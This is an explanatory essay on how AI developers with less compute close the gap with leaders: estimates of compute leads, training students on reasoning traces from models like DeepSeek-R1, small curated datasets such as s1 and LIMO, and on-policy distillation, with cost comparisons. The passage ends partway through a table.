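# How AI developers with less compute catch up through distilled reasoning traces and published reinforcement learning recipes

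## What a compute lead predicts, and how followers can do better

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers have improved these models chiefly by using more compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform to train and run them. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have far more compute than Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They also have far more than most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further.

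Several other companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The best known is DeepSeek's R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of its admittedly speculative figure for o1. A company with ten times a rival's compute ought to stay well ahead, but training on text written by stronger models and reusing other developers' published training methods help explain how rivals catch up.

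The leader is the developer with the strongest models, and a follower is a developer with less compute and weaker models. The compute ratio is the leader's computing power for AI development divided by the follower's. The lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability.

### How developers train and run a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a very large body of text. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. All later training is called post-training.

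In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer picks example answers in advance and trains the model to predict them token by token. This uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, applied to different text. Either people or another model can write the examples.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The developer needs a way to score answers but doesn't need worked solutions. However, the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, and chips do this work less efficiently than ordinary training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume a lower rate of chip use in RL than in pretraining or SFT.

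Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same stock of chips. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Reasoning models use more compute for inference than earlier models did because they write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through the problem step by step before giving a final answer. A trace shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself, so it is valuable for training another developer's model. Training on traces this way is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher.

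### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose that capability depends only on compute, and that the leader's and the follower's compute both grow by a factor g each year. The leader has K today and the follower has K/R, where R is the compute ratio. After t years the follower has (K/R) × g^t. It draws level with the leader's present position when that equals K, so when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives the lead in years:

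t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Ten is a reasonable round number for R. According to Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This compares companies' yearly spending on all their compute and does not directly measure the size of any single training run. The underlying figures, in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, cover unequal periods: $6.8 billion for Anthropic over the full year, $180 million for MiniMax over three quarters, and $192 million for Z.ai over half a year. Scaling the two Chinese companies up to a full year leaves a ratio of about 11. On R&D compute alone, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and about 22 times as much as MiniMax. The Anthropic numbers come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026*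 (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin, gives a similar ratio for data centre investment, citing an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that American corporations invested about ten times as much last year as Chinese ones.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so g = 5. With R = 10, the lead is 2.303 / 1.609 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for g runs from 4 to 6, which corresponds to leads from 20 months down to 15.

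R and g don't match in this calculation, because R describes spending and g describes training runs. Spending has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in compute spending at a factor of 4 a year for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, and OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With slower growth, a follower takes longer to make up the same ratio.

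| Growth factor g | What grows at about this rate | Lead if R = 10 | Lead if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | OpenAI's compute spending | 25 months | 33 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's compute spending; OpenAI's computing capacity | 20 months | 26 months |
| 5 | Compute of the largest training runs | 17 months | 22 months |
| 15 | Training compute, with methods that also improve threefold a year for both sides | 10 months | 13 months |

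These numbers are fairly close together because they depend on the logarithm of R. At g = 5, an error of a factor of two in R changes the result by only about five months.

The table's last row drops the assumption that only compute matters. Epoch AI estimates that better methods and data cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If leader and follower both get every improvement at once, this threefold saving combines with the follower's fivefold annual growth in compute to make a 15-fold gain, and a tenfold compute lead lasts about 10 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress in methods at 3.5 times a year, which barely changes the result. The same paper offers some support for tying capability to compute, though from only two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both families, the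 length of task a model could complete rose with training compute along the same roughly straight line on logarithmic scales.

So compute alone predicts a lead of 15 to 25 months, or perhaps 10 if methods spread instantly. That assumption favors the follower, because leaders keep many of their methods secret. But since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

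### What a follower does not have to pay for

The formula also assumes that a follower must use as much compute as the leader did to develop each capability, but this is false. Most of a leader's R&D compute goes into finding out what works, including small trial runs, synthetic data, failed ideas and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of the models it released. A follower that knew everything OpenAI had learned could skip the other 90%. It would need only about a tenth of the leader's budget, which would cancel a tenfold compute lead.

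No follower is in that position. If followers were skipping the search, final runs should take up most of their R&D compute, but Denain and Wu find shares of only 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that it learns from the leaders, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to around 12% when its Hailuo video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars.

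An economic model of the same process appears in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of what a pause in AI development would require. Gan splits the follower's monthly progress into two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term stands for diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Compute doubles every six months in this model, so a follower without diffusion would need half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. Gan's follower stays six months behind while doing its own research at only about 13% of the leader's pace, because diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan derives these percentages from two judgments in a published scenario, not from measurements. The judgments are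 that the follower lags by about six months and that it would catch up in about twelve months if the leader stopped.

The form of the equation matters more than its numbers. Diffusion shrinks as the gap shrinks, and at zero gap the follower has nothing left to learn from the leader, so learning from a leader can keep a follower close behind but can't put it ahead. The shrinking diffusion is also why the follower in this model needs twelve months to make up a six-month lag, even when the leader stands still.

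### Three routes, and the condition they have to meet

Epoch AI's essay lists three options for a follower: inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. According to the essay, each option narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. For example, if a new algorithm halves the compute everyone needs to train a model, a leader with ten times the follower's compute keeps the same advantage.

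Invention is the only one of the three options that could put a follower ahead. DeepSeek has produced notable methods, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Having less compute may encourage such work, since a risky idea that fails wastes less in a small training run than in a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute, and the leader has more of it. Some inventions also save more compute at larger scale; Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Leaders also pay better, with early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic around twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favours the leader.

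A follower can copy a leader's work with very little information. When Google DeepMind showed its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the outline of its design, but within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Just by knowing that something is possible, a competitor can tell where to put its effort. But Epoch AI points out that a follower still has to run its own training, which might take three months while the leader moves on, and that leaders also get ideas from followers' papers.

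A two-way flow can still help one side more than the other. A leader that already has a working RL method gains little from reading about GRPO, while a follower without one doesn't have to develop its own. Published recipes can therefore meet the condition to some degree even when everyone is free to read them. The degree depends on how much of the recipe the leader already had, which outsiders rarely know.

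Using the leader's models is the clearest case of a method that helps followers more than the leader. A follower can buy access to a stronger model, collect its answers and train on them, while the leader has much less to gain from a weaker model's answers. Epoch AI finds this the most convincing of its three explanations for how followers keep up, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

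### What "distillation" means

That last practice is usually called distillation, though the word's meaning has changed. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users with little compute. They noticed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. Shown a picture of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". An ordinary label ("BMW") leaves this information out, so they trained the small model to match the large model's full list of probabilities.

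Many of those probabilities are too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them first. A network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a "temperature", normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so the small ones have more effect on the student's training. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single setting for that digit, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test,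 because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so distillation in this strict sense needs the teacher's probability for each of them at every position in the text. A model's owner can get these probabilities, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model typically get only text.

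Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, moved distillation toward its looser meaning while working on machine translation. They had the teacher translate every sentence in the training set, then trained the student on those translations as the correct answers. The student learns less from each position because it sees one chosen token instead of a spread of probabilities. But the method needs no access to the teacher's internals, and the teacher can finish translating before the student starts training. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still treats matching probabilities and training on the teacher's text as the two standard families of distillation methods in translation.

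Despite objections, policy debates now use "distillation" mostly for the second family. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described distillation as the systematic use of outputs from more advanced models to train less capable ones. Epoch AI considers this an abuse of terminology. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* notes that nobody can secretly distil a closed model in the original sense, though a student model can still learn much from its answers.

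The same distillation technique can be used with or without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, counts distillation as authorized when a company uses its own models, for instance to make a cheaper version of its flagship, or when an open model's licence allows it. It uses "adversarial" for covert or indirect collection of a model's outputs, often against the developer's terms of use. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. "Unauthorized" is a safer word, because "adversarial" suggests an intent to cause harm, and a company may only want a cheaper way to build a good product. Unauthorized distillation is hard to detect because, as the Forum concedes, every collection method it lists also has harmless uses. A customer who asks for ten thousand worked solutions in mathematics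 might be testing the model or building a training set.

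## Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces

To train a student model on a stronger teacher model's reasoning traces, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's traces and answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The best-documented example comes from DeepSeek, which released six smaller models distilled from R1 in January 2025 and described the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek owned the teacher, but a developer using someone else's model would go through the same steps.

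### From prompts to a training set

The most useful prompts are problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek mainly used mathematics and programming problems, whose answers it could check by comparing them with known answers or running the code against tests. It took its mathematics prompts only from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question, because a model trained on benchmark questions gets a misleadingly high score. DeepSeek concedes that this filter could miss reworded questions.

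To collect traces, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. When simple rules weren't enough to check a response, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that were hard to read, including those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

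About 600,000 reasoning samples remained after filtering. DeepSeek added some 200,000 samples on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some of them reused from V3's training data. The full set has 804,745 samples and about 4.3 billion tokens. The mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens, the programming samples about 7,400, and the general samples about 1,400.

### The loss, and why the trace matters more than the answer

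The student then trains on these samples with SFT. For a prompt x and a teacher's response of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and everything the teacher wrote before it. A token the student gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most at the points where it would have written something else. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the teacher score text the student has written.

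One problem in DeepSeek's set is to find the whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum is also a whole number. In the trace, the model treats the sum as the length of a path, finds the minimum with calculus, and gets a formula that looks suspiciously simple. It rechecks its steps, factorises 289 to reach the correct answer, n = 12, and substitutes 12 back into the formula to check it.

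A student trained only on the answer "12" gets feedback on a token or two, and it can reduce the loss by memorising the number. The trace gives it feedback on every step, and each step follows fairly predictably from the ones before. A model also does a limited amount of calculation per token, so a student that has learned to write long traces can do far more calculation before it answers.

Experiments support this explanation. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2025) trained students on whole examples but varied which parts counted toward the loss. The experiments used seven teacher-student pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and tested the students on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Students did about as well when only the trace counted as when everything did, and they did worst when only the final answer counted.

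A trace usually contains the question and the answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check 100 examples from each of two datasets. In each dataset, it judged that at least 97% of the traces covered all the substance of the question and at least 89% covered all the substance of the final response. Their experiment also trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

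*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) used ordinary SFT and removed the trace altogether. On a mix of mathematics, science, medical and general-knowledge tests, a 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.2% after training on full traces and 78.1% after training on answers alone. In those runs the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all of the model's parameters, the answers-only student fell to 55.0% and almost always kept writing until it reached the length limit.

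### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 models as students and trained them for two or three passes through the 800,000 samples. It used no RL on the students, although it expected RL to improve them substantially. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, averaged over repeated attempts. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

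| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek's own 671B base model after SFT on the same set | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
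| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The number in each student's name is its parameter count in billions. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved 9.3%. The two scored about the same on the science questions. Larger students did better on almost every test, and DeepSeek's own much larger base model benefited more from the same data than any of them.

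Most of the students' traces came from the intermediate version, so it is a better comparison for them than R1 itself. The 32B student came within 1.4 points of that version's 74.0% on AIME but fell 8.6 points short of it on GPQA Diamond.

The only training DeepSeek reports for the R1 student models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sampled text, so a developer using this method needs only full reasoning traces from the teacher. Epoch AI instead describes the students as trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token.

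### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

To test whether a 32B model could reach the same level through RL alone, DeepSeek trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on mathematics, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps. In each step, the model generated 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The total was more than 5 million attempts, over six times the number of samples in the distillation set.

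| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL alone brought the model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model, but distillation did better on every test. This is probably because RL can only reinforce solutions the model finds, while distillation lets it copy a larger model's better solutions without having to search for them. DeepSeek had run into this problem early in the project, when it tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores barely changed, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive.

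The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company with no strong reasoning model to distil from would have to build one first, and DeepSeek used far more compute on R1 than on any student. But a developer that distils from another company's model doesn't have to repeat that model's RL, so for that developer the comparison is fair. The comparison also rests on only one run with one RL recipe, and developers have published better recipes since. DeepSeek itself expects that further advances may still require stronger base models and more RL.

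### Getting by with a thousand examples

Several groups soon got much of the benefit with far less data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and collected a trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 examples covering 50 subjects, mostly by sampling across subjects and favouring questions with long traces.

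Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for the closely related H800. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems.

The final model, s1-32B, scored 56.7%, but two of its correct answers depended on a technique that needs no further training. When the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. Muennighoff and colleagues call this budget forcing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they later made an improved version, s1.1, by replacing Gemini's traces with R1's.

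The NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley trained a model on about 17,000 examples with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025) put the training cost at under $450. The model card, *Sky T1 32B Preview*, lists 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 chip-hours, which implies a price of about $3 per chip-hour. In NovaSky's tests, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA Diamond. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on AIME for the same starting model, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the test setup.

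Press coverage overstated Sky-T1's results. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) said it outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, but NovaSky had compared it with o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model. Sky-T1 scored slightly higher than o1-preview in mathematics but 18 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The full o1 scored 74.4% on AIME.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 817 training examples, selected from tens of millions of candidate problems. They discarded problems that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve within a few attempts, then kept those that even R1 and other strong reasoning models often got wrong. LIMO reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, which the paper compares with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples. The comparison shows how much the choice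 of examples matters, but not how much LIMO improved on the model it was trained from.

The next table compares these models with DeepSeek's 32B student. It also includes Bespoke-32B, whose developers used the same number of examples as NovaSky but took their traces from R1.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no added traces | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
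| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | – |
| s1-32B, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The teams didn't all test their models in the same way, so small differences in scores mean little. But the returns from adding examples clearly diminish. DeepSeek's student trained on 800 times as many examples as s1-32B and gained less than 2 points more on MATH-500, though it gained over 20 more on the harder AIME problems. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could ever match DeepSeek's result.

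### Drawing out what the base model already has

A thousand worked solutions contain far less mathematics than a model reads in pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that the base model already has the knowledge and that the examples show it how to use it. They think a small set is enough if pretraining covered the subject thoroughly and the examples show good reasoning at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1, describing reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained parameters.

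The s1 data support this. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reach the right answer, according to the team's automatic grader. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. If a student mainly learned facts and results from traces, training on a set that was nearly half wrong should have seriously hurt its performance.

The choice of the thousand traces matters. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked examples at random, only for length, or only for variety, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the carefully chosen 1,000. Quantity can apparently make up for careless selection, but training takes longer.

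Recent base models may have acquired some of this hidden ability by absorbing reasoning traces during pretraining, since web pages contain a growing number of AI-written solutions. In that case, training on the thousand examples would partly complete an earlier, accidental distillation. DeepSeek tested for this with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, the month before o1. After RL without any traces from a teacher, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So at least some of the ability was there without exposure to the long traces of reasoning models. However, DeepSeek's distilled 7B student, which started from a newer base model, scored much higher, at 55.5%.

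If this account is broadly right, training on traces can turn a good base model into a reasoning model with little compute, but it doesn't make up well for weak pretraining. A developer with less compute still has to train a strong base model or download one. All the student models in the tables above, except DeepSeek's own, started from models that Alibaba or Meta had pretrained and released.

### Shorter traces

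Long traces are expensive to collect and train on, and parts of them add little. Chen and colleagues kept only the first half of every example and found that students retained about 94% of their accuracy on average, while training time, memory and computation all fell by about half. Training on the second half gave much worse results. Early in a trace, the model sets up the problem and chooses an approach, and later it often rechecks an answer it has already found. However, all their examples were under 4,000 tokens, well below the average for DeepSeek's mathematics samples, so the result may not hold for harder problems.

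Griot and colleagues rewrote traces instead of cutting them. Two large open-weight teachers each produced about 280,000 correct traces, and two other models then condensed these to 9% to 21% of their original length. Training ran 2 to 7.6 times faster on the condensed versions. The students also learned to reason more briefly, producing traces 3 to 19 times shorter.

Overall accuracy fell in every comparison when students trained on condensed traces instead of full ones. For the 9-billion-parameter student with all parameters trained, the overall score fell from 86.6% with full traces to 83.4% or 81.7% with condensed ones, depending on which model condensed them. The larger students lost the most accuracy on medical questions, perhaps because medical traces are dense with facts and contain little that can be cut. One student did better at mathematics with condensed traces, but only because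 after training on full traces it often reached its output limit before finishing.

Truncating traces to the length of the most heavily condensed ones usually worked no better than condensing them, and was often clearly worse for the weaker students. Truncation still gave a lower training loss, because it keeps the beginning of a trace and drops the difficult middle, leaving text that is easier to predict. A low training loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a set of traces will teach a student.

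Faster training is only a minor benefit to a follower trying to match a leader, because SFT on traces already takes little compute. Shorter answers save compute every time someone uses the model, which may justify losing a few points of accuracy. The experiments also suggest that a follower with access to only a shortened version of a teacher's reasoning still gets most of the benefit, at least on tests like these, many of which are multiple-choice.

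### What the training costs

A standard rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Epoch AI rounds DeepSeek's data to 4 billion tokens. One pass through it with a 32-billion-parameter student therefore takes:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 0.02% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the total is 0.04% to 0.06%.

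These percentages understate the compute behind a distilled model, because they compare the last stage of one model's training with the whole training of another. Most of R1's compute went into pretraining. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about four-fifths of Epoch AI's total. Pretraining a 32B student on as much text would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3,700 times as much as one pass through the traces. A follower that downloads its base model does avoid that compute, but the saving comes from the open-weight release rather than the traces.

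It is fairer to compare only the models' post-training. DeepSeek reports its compute use in H800 hours. The student's figure in the table below is an estimate that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
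| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Fine-tuning a 32B student, two or three passes | about 1,100–1,600 | about $2,000–3,000 |

On these numbers, fine-tuning the student takes about 1% of the chip time that DeepSeek spent on post-training R1 and its predecessor. The reduction applies only to post-training.

Creating the data took at least three times as long as this fine-tuning. The teacher has to generate every response token by token, including those the developer later rejects. A follower without its own teacher either runs an open-weight one on its own chips or pays the leader's price for every token. A small final dataset can require far more generation than its size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces, but they collected 59,000 to choose from and ran two more models on the questions to find the difficult ones.

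The calculation also leaves out trial runs and failed experiments. DeepSeek's totals in the table exclude its trials on a 30-billion-parameter model before it scaled up and its failed attempts at RL on small models. The $450 for Sky-T1 appears to cover only the final run, since 152 chip-hours at ordinary rental prices account for all of it.

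## Learning from open-weight teachers token by token

A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher can run it over any text, including text the student generated, and see the probability it gives to each token. This makes on-policy distillation possible, in which the student attempts a problem, the teacher scores every token of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

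*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by Thinking Machines, an American AI company founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, explains what training a student on its own attempts adds to fine-tuning on traces. If a student trained with SFT alone makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a position unlike any in its training data, so it is more likely to go wrong again. These errors build up over a long trace. A student that trains on its own attempts gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

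### How the teacher scores a token

The score for a token compares the probabilities that the two models gave it. For a prompt x and the student's response y_1, y_2 and so on, the penalty on token y_t is:

penalty = ln P_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) − ln P_teacher(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If the student assigned a probability of 0.5 to the token it generated and the teacher assigned that token 0.05, the penalty is ln(0.5) − ln(0.05) = ln(10), or about 2.3.

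The penalty can also be negative, which makes it a reward. Suppose only one other token was possible at that position, so the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.95. If the student had written that token, the penalty would have been ln(0.5 / 0.95), or about −0.64. The student writes each token half the time, so the average penalty is 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher. It is never negative and is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability.

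Training follows the same steps as RL, with a different reward. The student writes several responses to each prompt. The teacher then processes each response in a single pass, which takes much less compute than writing one. The reward for each token is the teacher's log probability for that token minus the student's. Thinking Machines notes that a developer whose RL software already penalises drift from a reference model can switch to this method by changing one line of code.

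One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. A small Qwen3 model treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, heavily penalized the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning. It barely penalized the final answer, which was wrong but entirely predictable from what came before.

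Ordinary RL would have given the whole response a single mark for being wrong, without showing where the reasoning failed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RL provides a roughly fixed number of bits of information per attempt, while token-level distillation provides an amount that grows with the attempt's length. With distillation, a 6,000-token solution gets 6,000 scores instead of one, though many will be close to zero.

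The scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness, so the student gets rewarded for repeating the teacher's errors. RL with a reliable checker doesn't have this problem and can keep improving a model after it has passed every available teacher.

### What the method needs

The average covers only text the student writes, so a step the student never takes gets no score. If the teacher would solve a problem with a technique that the student gives almost no probability, the student may not try it even once in training. Thinking Machines therefore starts with SFT on a teacher's traces to introduce new kinds of reasoning, then uses on-policy distillation to make the good ones more likely.

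The two models also need to divide text into tokens in the same way, since the formula compares their probabilities for the same token. This limits which downloaded teachers a follower can use with a given student. The teachers in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) share their student's tokenizer, the component that divides the text. Even with a shared tokenizer, the two models may give high probability to quite different tokens at the same point, and *Branch and Consolidate* notes that this makes the teacher's scores harder for the student to use.

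Developers also choose how much of the teacher's distribution to use. LMSYS (2026) describes training software called Miles, in which the teacher can score either the one token the student wrote or several of the student's most likely candidates. Scoring only the written token is simplest, but *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a paper on the method's failures, reports that the resulting estimate is surprisingly brittle on long tasks. A developer who has the teacher's weights can compare the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position.

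### Costs compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four stages of post-training, including RL. Six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, instead went through what Alibaba calls strong-to-weak distillation. Alibaba first trained them on responses from larger Qwen3 models, then had them generate their own responses and trained them to match the token probabilities of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

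Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with RL as the second step, starting each from a model that had already trained on the teacher's responses:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's responses only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU hours, which at $2 an hour would cost $3,600 instead of about $36,000. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 tries, so the student was finding solutions it had previously missed as well as becoming more consistent.

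As in DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and RL, the resources used to produce the teacher aren't counted. The student still scored below Qwen3-32B, the weaker of the two teachers, which scored 81.4 on AIME and 68.4 on GPQA Diamond.

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. It first fine-tuned the model on 400,000 prompts with responses from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. It then compared two ways to reach 70%:

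| Step | AIME 2024 | Teacher's compute (FLOP) | Student's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
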